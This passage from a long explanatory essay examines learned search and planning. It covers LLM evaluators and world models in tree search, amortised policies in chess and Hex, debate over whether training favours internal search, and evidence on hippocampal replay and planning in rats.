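| GPT-3.5, shown the result of running each program | 67.0% | 66.0% | 22.3% | 22.7% |
| Perfect evaluator | 71.0% | 76.2% | 27.0% | 29.3% |

Without seeing the results of running the programs, GPT-3.5 scored a correct program above a wrong one in 67.0% of pairs on Spider and 64.3% on Bird. With the results, it did so in 90.0% and 89.2% of pairs, but tree search still gained almost nothing over reranking, and on Bird it took 263 seconds per question, compared with 18 for reranking. Bad scores harm tree search more than reranking because tree search may commit to a wrong partial program and never explore the right one.

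The 90% threshold applies only to these tasks and to random errors. A real evaluator may make the same mistake every time, and more searching would not correct it. The real evaluators' pairwise accuracy is also a different measure from the artificial evaluator's accuracy.

Cinquin and colleagues also found that their evaluator, a process reward model trained to score individual reasoning steps, was less reliable earlier in a solution. Near the end, its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with whether the answer was correct, compared with about 0.37 ten steps earlier. This is a problem for tree search, which has to use the early scores to decide what to explore, whereas best-of-N can rely on the final ones.

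In the ten-step example, if each step is right 95% of the time, about 60% of complete answers are right. If an evaluator then accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, 93% of the answers it accepts are right. If the search instead checks every step with a weaker evaluator, which accepts 70% of right steps and 40% of wrong ones, only 74% of the resulting answers are right.

The evaluator is not always the weakest part. Yao and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one role at a time:

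| Model that proposes | Model that scores | Game of 24 puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

A weaker evaluator lowered the score by 10 percentage points, and a weaker proposer lowered it by 43. In this game, the model can check a position by trying a few sums, but an evaluator cannot select a good move that the proposer never suggests.

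### How errors build up in a simulation

When a search looks several steps ahead, errors in its predictions build up, and the world model can become the weakest part. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) measured this in three simulated worlds. A language model predicting each step made its first error after about 1.4 steps on average in one world, 2 in another and 11 in the third. None of its 24 simulations stayed exactly right for 20 steps. When a model wrote a program to simulate the world, and the researchers checked the program, all 24 simulations were exact.

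An inexact simulation can still be good enough for planning. *From Word to World* (2025) trained a language model to simulate text-based games and measured consistency, meaning how well plans made in the simulation carry over to the real game. Consistency was between 91% and 96% in three games with clear rules. The simulations drifted more in open-ended settings, but starting from real search results raised consistency in one of them from 56% to nearly 100%. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) similarly improved simulations of computer use by giving the model relevant tutorials, especially when it had to predict many steps.

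WebDreamer did best when it looked only one step ahead. At two and three steps it still beat the agent without lookahead, but by less. The model tended to propose actions that would help with the task even when the predicted page did not offer them. Every sequence then looked promising, so the evaluator had little basis for telling them apart.

Searching among more candidates can also exploit the simulator's errors. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), an agent in a game with several players used a language model to predict the board after each candidate move. When the model was not given the other players' moves, considering more candidates increased the predicted benefit but not the real one. Overestimated values caused the same failure in MR.Q, but here the overestimate came from the world model.

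### A critic with a second use

Liu and colleagues kept the PPO critic after training and used it as the evaluator in a Monte Carlo tree search, with the trained policy proposing the next token. This is the clearest case of search using a part that training had built for a different purpose. The search needed no learned world model, because adding a token to a text produces the next state exactly.

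In one task, the policy had to continue a negative text in a positive way, or the reverse. Given "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one", the policy favoured the word "bad". After looking a few tokens ahead, the search chose "person" and reached a positive ending.

| Method | Success at positive endings | Success at negative endings |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 52.4% | 65.3% |
| Best of 50 complete texts, chosen by the critic | 51.5% | 65.6% |
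| Tree search with the critic | 86.7% | 91.1% |

The critic was much more useful inside the search than for choosing among finished texts. Success fell when the researchers replaced it with the reward model, which had learned to judge complete texts. Success also fell sharply when they kept the critic but scored only the next token, without a tree. Training the policy for four times as many steps did not match the search. On questions that require common sense, the search raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. It used roughly 100 times the computation of ordinary generation, before savings from reusing parts of the tree.

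The critic worked in the search without further training, but Liu and colleagues had to change the search to fit it. Standard tree search gives untried actions a value of zero. The critic's estimates could be in the tens, so the first action tried could look far better than the untried ones, and the search would stop exploring. The researchers solved this by starting each untried action at the estimated value of the current text.

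### What the scaffold still has to supply

After training only to predict text, LLaMA-33B could predict the result of a step and judge whether the step was useful. A usable world model and evaluator can therefore exist before any search, and a short program can supply the selection loop. This removes much of the difficulty in the earlier payoff example, where training had to build all three parts from almost nothing.

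As with AlphaGo, however, the program provides the coordination that gradient descent would have to build inside the network. It keeps the candidates separate, passes each prediction to the evaluator, stores the scores and acts on the comparison. The parts also share a format from the start, because the program passes everything as text, which the model can read in any role.

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the model has to organise the search itself. Agents could try actions in an exact copy of the environment before taking them. The tasks included Sokoban, navigation and moving objects with a robot arm.

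| Model | Success without the simulator | Success with the simulator available | Share of tasks in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | Nearly 100% |

Only the two GPT-5 models improved, and only slightly. Forcing the agents to simulate before every action reduced success further. The simulator made no errors in these tasks, so the problem was how the agents used it. They often used it to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several, or kept planning without making progress. Newer models may do better, but these results show that giving a capable model a perfect simulator is not enough to produce useful search.

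Qian and colleagues suggest training agents to decide when to simulate and to compare possibilities. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) goes further and trains an agent to produce its own simulation before it acts. If such training succeeds, it will show that gradient descent can connect the parts when researchers design the training for that purpose. It is harder to say whether gradient descent would connect them when the training rewards only good actions, partly because a policy might learn to choose those actions without searching.

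## Policies that absorb the results of search

Amortised search is a policy trained to output what a search would have found, without doing the search. It is the main alternative to internal search as an explanation for skilled behaviour. Once a model has such a policy, learning to search may do little to improve its performance in training.

### Solving each case or learning the answers

Beren Millidge distinguishes two kinds of optimiser in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). A direct optimiser works out the best answer to each case as it comes up, as Monte Carlo tree search does. An amortised optimiser learns a general map from cases to answers, then applies it to new cases. Amos (2024), in *Amortized optimization-based reasoning and AI*, writes the direct version as

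y*(x) ∈ argmin f(y; x),

where x is the case, y ranges over the possible answers and f is the cost of an answer. The amortised version is a network with parameters θ that approximates the solution:

ŷ_θ(x) ≈ y*(x).

For the maze agent, x is a junction, y is a turn, and f is the expected return with its sign reversed.

To amortise computation is to spread it over time. Suppose a search uses 100 network evaluations per decision, the policy uses one, and training the policy takes as much computation as 990,000 evaluations. The policy saves 99 evaluations per decision, so the savings equal the computation used in training after 10,000 decisions.

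Amos's *Tutorial on amortized optimization* gives formulas for two common ways to train the map. One minimises the average of ‖ŷ_θ(x) − y*(x)‖², the squared distance between the network's answer and the correct one, so something has to solve the training cases first. The other minimises the average of f(ŷ_θ(x)), the value of the objective at the network's own answer. This needs no solved cases, so a policy can learn good answers even if nothing has ever searched for them.

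A direct optimiser can use extra computation to search deeper, and with unlimited computation it would find the best answer. With the same computation, an amortised optimiser would learn to predict the answers in its training data perfectly, whether or not they were good. For example, if every recorded run turns right at the junction, the policy will learn to turn right.

One objection to the distinction between direct and amortised optimisation is that real systems mix them. AlphaGo's tree search is direct, but it relies on amortised policy and value networks. Millidge accepts this and expects advanced AI to be a mostly amortised hybrid. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a 2023 summary of the idea, treats the two as ends of a spectrum.

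A more serious difficulty is that a network trained to output answers might compute them by searching. "Amortised" describes only how the network learned, not how it computes its answers. Millidge is uncertain but thinks a fixed number of layers makes it difficult to run a powerful search within one forward pass, though Millidge notes that a search could also run across several passes.

### How a policy learns from a search

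A search and a policy can improve each other in a cycle. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced this method as expert iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. In the maze, one round might go as follows:

1. The search starts from the current policy, which gives left a probability of 0.4, right 0.4 and ahead 0.2.
2. After 100 simulated runs, the search has tried left 65 times, right 30 times and ahead 5 times.
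3. Training moves the policy towards 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05. It also moves the value function towards the results that the agent actually obtained.
4. The next search starts from the improved policy and value function. It wastes fewer runs on the trapdoor, so it can examine the corridors more thoroughly and produce a better target for the next round.

*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) notes that a search finds a good action for one state but learns nothing that carries over to others. A network can generalise, so a policy network can be trained to imitate the search's results and then used to guide the next search. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both use this cycle. The policy improves more slowly once the search rarely finds anything better than the policy's first choice.

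If engineers remove the search after training, they still have a network that proposes moves and estimates who is winning. Its playing strength varies a great deal. AlphaGo Zero lost more than 2,000 rating points without its search. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network rated 1,658 on its own reached 3,251 with 100,000 search steps per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 of those points.

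Part of the loss comes from the training target. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) points out that a search's visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search. A sharp attack, for example, may be right only for a player that can calculate the follow-up. The policy also learns from games played with search, so when it plays without search it makes different mistakes and reaches positions it has rarely seen.

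To correct both problems, Miłosz and colleagues trained a strong chess network further on games it played against itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. Another copy, trained only on puzzles, improved most at solving them but lost about 260 rating points, so search evidently contributes more to a game than finding the kind of winning move that puzzles test.

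### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how much of a chess engine's search a network could absorb. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest engine at the time, spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimate for a given position and move. To play, the network scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score, with no explicit search through later positions.

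The largest transformer reached a Lichess rating of 2,895 in blitz (fast games) against humans, but only 2,299 against other programs. Possible reasons are that humans resign lost games while programs play on, that ratings in the two groups are not comparable, and that programs exploit its mistakes more reliably. The transformer also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so it had not simply memorised them.

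Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs, with and without search:

| Player | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | 1,777 | 2,470 |
| AlphaZero, value network | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network | 2,292 | 2,858 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | 2,299 | Not tested |
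| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Not tested | 2,711 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Each program's search uses both its policy and value networks, so a single rating covers the networks and the search together. The transformer finished 412 rating points below the version of Stockfish used to train it.

The chess transformer also had three known weaknesses. It could not detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw, because its input did not include earlier moves. In winning positions, it gave several moves the same top score and could switch between plans without finishing the game. In one game, a smaller version with 9 million parameters chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. The researchers reduced this problem by letting Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all scored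 above 99%, so the transformer had some help from search in games it had almost won. It also made occasional tactical mistakes.

Newer networks play better without search than earlier ones did. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 191 million parameters on games that Leela had played with search. Its policy was rated 2,374, compared with 2,299 on the same scale for the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, and used about a fifty-sixth of the computation per move. Choosing the move that led to the best-valued position raised its rating to 2,466.

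A good policy can outplay a weaker policy that searches. *CHSM8* (October 2026) rated several strong networks without search between about 2,230 and 2,580, based on games against Stockfish. ChessLFM, another model, improved its rating from 1,687 to 2,001 when it used its own search, which took about 30 times as long per move. Two of the *CHSM8* models, using a single forward pass, still beat ChessLFM with search.

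The best chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. These ratings come from a different scale, so the exact gap is unknown. Miłosz and colleagues warn against calling networks without search "grandmasters", because the evidence comes mostly from online blitz and games between programs, and nobody has tested the networks in slow games.

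Even a very strong policy can miss something that a one-move search would find. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a position where Leela's network could checkmate in one move. The network gave the checkmate a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced the error to internal features that gave too much weight to defence.

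These results leave open whether the networks search internally. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an ordinary Q-network could probably play chess well only if it learned something like a tree search internally. Strong play by a single network is compatible with that suggestion, and Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that one of Leela's networks looks ahead to future moves. The effect of depth is only weak evidence of search, because more layers allow more complex heuristics as well as more steps of search. When Ruoss and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed, puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 79.5% with 8 and 81.3% with 16, then fell to 79.5% with 32.

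### Exchanging search for training

A policy's strength depends on how much computation went into training it. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved them at different stages of training, and varied the amount of search they used when playing.

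On the 9×9 board, a player trained with ten times as much computation needed about 15 times less computation per move to play at the same strength. If a player needed 450 units per move, ten times the training would reduce this to 30, and 100 times the training to 2. More training can replace search only until the search has shrunk to a single evaluation.

Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training, since search only has to solve the current position while training has to work for every position. The result makes amortisation attractive for a system that will make many decisions. But the models reached perfect play on this board, so extra training may replace less search in games like chess. The extra training also included a search before each move, so it moved much of the searching from play to training.

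### Absorbing written steps

Language models can absorb reasoning that they first write out. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) defines internalisation as changing a network's weights so that it carries out a procedure in far fewer steps. In one task, a transformer had to give the final total of 15 to 25 numbers, with the count starting again from 0 whenever it reached n. With n = 7, the inputs 5, 4 and 6 take the total from 0 to 5, then 2, then 1.

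The researchers trained small transformers in three ways:

- With only the final answer as a target, the transformers failed to learn the task.
- With every intermediate number written out, they learned it easily, and it usually still worked on unusual inputs.
- With the intermediate numbers written out at first and then gradually removed, they often learned to give the answer immediately. They were much less reliable on unusual inputs than transformers that wrote out the steps.

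A one-layer transformer could sometimes absorb all the steps, so it can't have carried them out one after another in successive layers. For a fixed number of parameters, wider networks also did better than deeper ones. Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that the networks found shortcuts that process many inputs in parallel. Absorption was harder when n was a prime such as 11 or 13 than when it was 14, 15 or 16. The researchers prove that a small transformer can represent the counter compactly when n breaks down into small factors, and suggest that this makes the counter easier to learn.

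The researchers also proved that absorption can make a hard problem learnable. The task was to decide whether a hidden selection of input bits contained an odd number of 1s. Finding the selection from final answers alone is computationally hard. A simplified one-layer transformer learned the task from written steps, then learned to answer directly as the researchers removed the steps one at a time.

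These experiments show that a network can reproduce the results of a procedure without keeping the procedure. They don't test search directly, because counting involves no choice between alternatives. But a policy trained on the results of a search may likewise contain no search, and may fail in unfamiliar situations where the search would have succeeded.

The experiments also show a weakness of amortisation as an alternative to learned search. A direct solution existed, but training could not find it without the intermediate steps. In expert iteration, programmers supply the search that generates the policy's training targets. A network that learns only from reward has no such targets, so a chess policy distilled from Stockfish does not prove that reward alone would produce an equally good one.

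### Why a good policy leaves little reason to search

If a policy already makes most of the right choices, search can improve only the rest. The earlier payoff example assumed that an agent without a working search guesses, and is right a quarter of the time. Suppose it instead has a policy that is right with probability q. Its payoff is then

q + (1 − q)mes,

and the slope that improves the selection loop is (1 − q)me. When q rises from 0.25 to 0.95, this slope becomes 15 times smaller. If all three parts start at 0.01, the time to build the search rises from 132 units to 1,980.

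The policy may also learn to act well before search develops, because it can improve a little with every update, whereas search needs several parts before it helps much. But a policy tends to make most of its mistakes in unfamiliar situations, so the advantage of search depends on how often training includes them. In the navigation experiment by Mittal and colleagues, a network without search did well in familiar halls but failed more than half the time in unfamiliar ones. Training that kept producing new kinds of hall would keep rewarding improvements to search.

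Hubinger and colleagues capture the effect of variety in the formula behind the earlier maze calculation. The best amount of search ability is

x* = argmax (P − f(x))/N + x,

where P is again the training effort in bits, f(x) the cost of x bits of search ability and N the number of situations. Suppose P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², so that each extra bit of search costs more than the last. The best x is N/2, unless training can't afford that much.

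| Situations (N) | Best x | Cost of search | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With 10 situations, search barely matters, because training can cover each one thoroughly. With 1,000 situations, the best x would be 500, but that would require 250,000 bits, more than are available. Training therefore uses all its available bits on search and gets ten times the benefit of tuning alone.

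The formula assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy. Chess has far more positions than any network could learn separately, yet the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained played well in positions it had not seen, because many positions call for similar responses. The relevant N is therefore much smaller than the number of positions. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N depends on how one divides the environment, and that limited computation at run time caps x.

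### Does training favour a compact search?

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training is biased toward simple solutions and that a search is a compact way to store a complicated policy. A maze with 100 squares has 9,900 possible pairs of a start and a different destination. A lookup table would have to store a first move for each pair, while a search needs only a map of which squares are adjacent and one procedure for finding a route. Even for a single route through a long maze, the procedure may take less space than a list of every turn.

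Critics of this compression argument reply that a short program is not necessarily a good use of a neural network. Programmers like short programs because their own time is expensive and they can often let the computer run longer. Gradient descent adjusts a network whose size and computation per forward pass are already fixed. Leaving parameters unused has no benefit, while a search takes up computation that a better set of heuristics could have used. For example, shuffling a list until it happens to be in order takes very little code, but it is a poor way to sort with a limit of 50 steps.

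The critics also question whether training tends to produce solutions with short descriptions. Weight decay, a common training technique, favours small parameter values, which is a different kind of simplicity. Defenders reply that compact solutions leave more parameters free to vary, so more settings produce them and training is more likely to find one. It remains unsettled whether these kinds of simplicity are the same.

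Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They expected a penalty on program length to favour search, and a penalty on running time to favour heuristics worked out during training. They also conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. The disagreement is therefore largely about which penalty is closer to real training.

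Defenders of learned search also argue that the critics have an inefficient kind of search in mind, one that lists thousands of complete plans and scores them all. Someone planning a shopping trip might instead find a free hour first, then choose a shop near where they will be. Each constraint rules out many plans at once.

General methods can also produce the heuristics that make a search efficient. One method is to ignore some of a problem's constraints and solve the easier version. Ignoring the walls of a maze, for example, gives the straight-line distance to the destination, which A* can use as a heuristic. The same heuristic works for any destination in the maze, so a network could learn it once and use it for many goals.

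The defenders' other main argument is that search problems contain smaller search problems. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle might pass through Sacramento, and finding the way to Sacramento is the same kind of task. A search procedure that accepts any destination can solve both. If training favours compact solutions, it should favour one reusable procedure over many separate ones.

Defenders of inner search agreed that generating and testing complete plans is too inefficient for training to find, except perhaps for small subproblems. The critics' case had been about programs that evaluate many candidates, and they accepted that networks might optimise in other ways. The arguments from general heuristics and recursion then made learned algorithms like A* seem substantially more likely, despite the resources they need. The critics' objection to the compression argument itself remained.

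Part of the dispute is over what counts as "search". Some defenders include any general method that takes a problem and returns a good plan. This could include solving a set of equations directly, without comparing candidates. Evidence that networks learn general problem-solving would therefore not be enough to show that they search internally in the sense used here.

The critics also noted that the argument from recursion applies mainly to recurrent networks, which can rerun the same procedure on each subproblem. The argument now also applies to language models that write out long chains of reasoning, because doing so lets a transformer rerun a procedure in the same way.

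## How animal and human brains came to plan

In most of the systems described so far, programmers wrote the selection loop, but some animals evolved the ability to plan. If the joint-requirement claim held for brains, these animals' ancestors would have had no use for a map, a value signal or a way of choosing between actions until they had all three.

### Parts with older jobs

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the mammalian brain, contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. Together these cells act as a map. Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018), in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, describe the hippocampus as important for memory, especially memory of places and events. An animal can use this map to recognise where it is and recall what happened there, even if it never compares routes.

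The brain also has something like an evaluator. Cells that release dopamine fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, much like the temporal-difference error. Their signal reaches a region called the striatum, where it changes how likely the animal is to repeat what it just did. The striatum is part of the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help select among competing actions. An animal cannot turn left and right at once, so it needs a way to select one action whether or not it predicts consequences.

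Comparisons between living species suggest that some of these parts are very old. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) notes that the basal ganglia are organised similarly in mammals and in lampreys, jawless fish whose lineage split from that of mammals about 560 million years ago. Fish and reptiles appear to have maps of their surroundings, but there is little evidence that they plan. Planning seems to require the hippocampus to work with the prefrontal cortex (at the front of the brain) in mammals, and with its counterpart in birds.

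This pattern fits a history in which maps and action selection came before planning, but living fish are not our ancestors, and they may plan in ways nobody has tested. The old value signals may also have been too crude for planning. According to *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior*, monkeys with damage to one frontal area no longer credit a reward to the choice that caused it, and instead repeat whatever they did while rewards were generally plentiful. The review suggests that animals without a prefrontal cortex may learn from this kind of general reward signal, which would be a poor guide for comparing two routes.

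### How to tell planning from habit

An animal that heads straight for food may be planning or following a habit. Outcome devaluation is one way to tell which. Suppose a rat learns that the left lever delivers banana pellets and the right lever delivers chocolate milk. The experimenter lets it eat all the banana pellets it wants, then offers both levers without delivering any food. If the rat predicts what each lever leads to and considers what it wants now, it will immediately press the left lever less. If it only has a stored value for pressing the left lever, it will keep pressing it as before, because it has never pressed that lever while full of banana.

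Some value signals in the brain change with appetite. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, that respond to an odour associated with a particular juice. These cells respond less after the animal has drunk its fill of that juice.

The two-step task uses chance instead of appetite. In the version in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022), a rat pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. Each choice opens the outcome port on the same side 80% of the time and the one on the opposite side 20% of the time. For some rats, these probabilities are reversed. One outcome port gives water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these reward probabilities swap at unpredictable times.

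Suppose the rat values both outcome ports at 0.5. It chooses left, happens to reach the right outcome port, and finds water. It raises its estimate for that port to 0.75 and lowers the other to 0.25, since only one port is good at a time. A planner then works out the value of each choice:

- Left: 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35
- Right: 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65

The planner switches to the right, although it has just been rewarded for going left. A creature of habit would go left again.

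All 19 rats showed the planner's pattern, along with a tendency to repeat earlier choices. Adding habit-like value learning to the researchers' model of the rats did not improve its fit to their behaviour. But the rats may not have compared the options at the moment of choice, because a memorised rule, such as "after water at the right outcome port, choose right", would produce the same pattern.

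### Sequences that run ahead of the animal

Recordings from the hippocampus come closer to showing lookahead as it happens. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) recorded up to 250 cells at once while rats searched for chocolate in a two-metre-square arena with 36 wells. Each rat alternated between finding an unpredictable well and returning to a home well, whose location changed every day.

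When the rats paused, their place cells sometimes fired in sequences that traced a path across the arena in about a tenth of a second. The home well was the most common endpoint for sequences that began away from it. The sequences also matched the route the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken. This was true even in the first 19 trials of each day, when every trip to the home well started from a new place, so the cells were not just repeating a practised journey. When the rat was about to go somewhere else, the sequences followed that route, and less of their activity represented the home well.

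Rats also pause at forks in a maze. Johnson and Redish found that during these pauses, the location represented by the place cells moved ahead of the animal. *Is there a pilot in the brain?* cites both findings as support for place cells having a role in planning paths, but neither shows that the brain scores the imagined paths.

### What replay is for

Researchers call these sequences replay because they often repeat earlier journeys. One theory treats replay as imagined practice, like Dyna's, that starts with the most useful memories. The theory defines the usefulness of a replay as gain times need, two terms that *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) also uses. Gain is how much replaying a memory would improve the animal's choices on each later visit to the remembered place. Need is how often the animal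 expects to be there, with sooner visits counting for more.

Suppose replaying the junction would improve the maze agent's return by 0.1 per visit (the gain), and the expected number of visits is five (the need). The replay is worth the product, 0.5. Replaying a distant dead end with a gain of 0.4 and a need of 0.5 is worth 0.2, so the agent replays the junction first. Before a journey, need is highest for the places ahead, so replay tends to run forwards. After an unexpected reward, gain is highest for the steps that led to it, so replay tends to run backwards.

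If this is right, planning and learning from memory could be the same operation at different times. To plan, an animal that already replayed its experiences after a reward would only need to replay them before a choice too. The theory specifies which memories would be best to replay, but not how a brain could find them without first trying them all. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (Diekmann, Cheng and Piray, 2023) proposes a simpler rule, in which the order of replay depends on how strong a memory is, how similar it is to the last one replayed, and whether the brain has replayed it recently.

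Other researchers doubt that replay guides the next choice. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, trained rats in an eight-arm maze. One arm held a large reward until the rat had collected it 4 to 15 times, and then the reward moved. Replay of an arm before the choice made the rat neither more nor less likely to go there. Replay favoured arms that had been rewarding in the past and arms that the rat had not visited lately, which might keep those memories from fading. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* also explains replay by how memory works, without assuming that its purpose is to improve behaviour. It allows that other systems might sometimes use the result to make decisions.

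Replay may serve both planning and memory preservation. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people replayed possible future paths more strongly before a choice when planning was more beneficial. After learning the outcome, they replayed paths they had visited less often recently.

The most direct test is to switch the hippocampus off. In *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus*, Duszkiewicz, Rossato and colleagues (2023) trained rats on Pfeiffer and Foster's task, then injected a drug that silenced most of the hippocampus. The rats took longer routes home on trials 2 to 4, while the location was still new, but after that they did as well as rats without the drug. The same dose severely impaired them in a water maze, where they had to remember the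 position of a hidden platform. Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex had no effect on the journeys home.

So a sequence that predicts the animal's route may not cause the animal to take it. Duszkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the rats worked out the direction home by keeping track of their own movements. The arena had no barriers, so the rats may have had little to plan. The result therefore doesn't rule out a causal role for replay in harder mazes, but it weakens the best-known evidence for one. The role of the hippocampus in memory is much better established than its role in planning, which is at least consistent with memory being the older function.

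### A value signal that teaches more than it chooses

Miller and colleagues used the two-step task to study what the value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex do. In most experiments, an animal chooses an option and then learns the value of that same option, so it is hard to tell whether a value signal is used for choosing or for learning. In the two-step task, the rat chooses between choice ports but learns the values of outcome ports.

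The researchers recorded 477 cells or small groups of cells in six rats. About 36% tracked the expected value of the outcome port the rat was visiting. Only 7% tracked the difference in value between the two choice ports, which a rat would need in order to choose, and 13% tracked the value of the port it had chosen.

In nine other rats, the researchers used light to silence the region for part of a trial. Silencing it while the rat was at the outcome port made the next choice less like a planner's, but silencing it later, before the next choice, had no detectable effect. The researchers then weakened different parts of their model to see which change produced the same behaviour.

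| What was weakened | Effect of the latest outcome on the next choice | Effect of earlier outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Model: use of values in choosing | Weaker | Weaker |
| Model: use of reward in learning | Weaker | Unchanged |
| Model: use of expected value in learning | Unchanged | Weaker |
| Rats: orbitofrontal activity at the outcome | No significant change | Weaker |

The rats' behavior matched the third row. An expected value is a running summary of earlier outcomes, so a learner that loses access to it still responds to the latest reward but is influenced much less by earlier ones. Miller and colleagues concluded that the orbitofrontal cortex supplies expected values to a learning process elsewhere in the brain, and that this process updates the values used for choosing.

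These rats planned and had a strong value signal, but they did not seem to use that signal directly to compare options. Instead, the signal trained something else, much as a critic trains a policy. A useful evaluator may therefore exist for a long time without being connected to the place where a planner would need it, so a new planner might not be able to simply use whatever evaluator the brain already had.

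The finding may not hold for every species or task. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) reports many cells that encoded the difference in value between two options. In other experiments that Miller and colleagues discuss, disrupting the orbitofrontal cortex in mice or monkeys changed their choices on the same trial. Many of those tasks involved different flavours, so the region may matter more for comparing different kinds of goods. However, silencing it in rats did not affect choices between flavours either. Alternatively, the region may always help to update the animal's policy, but do so after the outcome in some tasks, which an observer would call learning, and just before the choice in others, which an observer would call deliberation.

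### When planning pays

Even if the parts were available, natural selection would have favoured joining them only where planning helped animals survive. Mugan and MacIver simulated a prey animal that had to cross a grid to safety while a predator hunted it. One version of the prey planned with Monte Carlo tree search, simulating up to 5,000 states before each move. The other version acted from habit. It picked from complete routes that had worked for the planner, favouring the more successful ones, and followed its route to the end wherever the predator went.

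In open environments resembling mid-water, planning helped more when the prey could see further, but habit did about as well. The best routes hugged the edges, which left little to decide. Very cluttered environments also left few options. Planning clearly beat habit only at intermediate levels of clutter, where the prey could hide behind obstacles and change its route as the predator moved. This advantage also depended on seeing far. When the researchers shortened the planner's visual range in these environments, its survival rate fell to about that of the habit-follower with full vision.

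Vertebrates began to move onto land about 380 million years ago, and their visual range grew roughly a hundredfold. Mugan and MacIver argue that land with patches of open and closed ground, like savanna, then gave planning an advantage it had rarely had in water. They think planning probably began earlier with simpler problems, such as finding a way around a predator's den. Brains may later have adapted their route-planning circuits to other uses, they think, such as making tools. Reptiles are a difficulty for this account, because many live on land and see well but show little sign of planning. Mugan and MacIver suggest that reptile brains may be too small or too slow to plan.

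The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit of planning, because it compares planning with habits that are fixed routes. Mugan and MacIver did not test a policy that responds to the predator's position without looking ahead. Such a policy might have done nearly as well as the planner. The planning prey also started with a complete map and an accurate model of the predator, so the experiment shows under what conditions planning would help, but not how an animal could acquire the ability to plan.

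In one study, however, a prey animal that planned only when entering or crossing well-connected areas, and otherwise followed habits, survived about as often as one that planned all the time. This suggests an easier route to planning, since occasional planning can be useful even if habits still control most behaviour.

### Learning when to stop and think

Jensen and colleagues studied whether a network could learn when planning is worth the time. Their agent had 20 seconds to reach a hidden goal in a small maze as many times as possible, starting from a new place each time. A move took 400 milliseconds. Instead of moving, the agent could spend 120 milliseconds on a rollout, an imagined run of up to eight moves. Its own policy chose the moves, and its own world model predicted the results. The agent then received the imagined moves as input, along with a signal for whether they had reached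 the goal.

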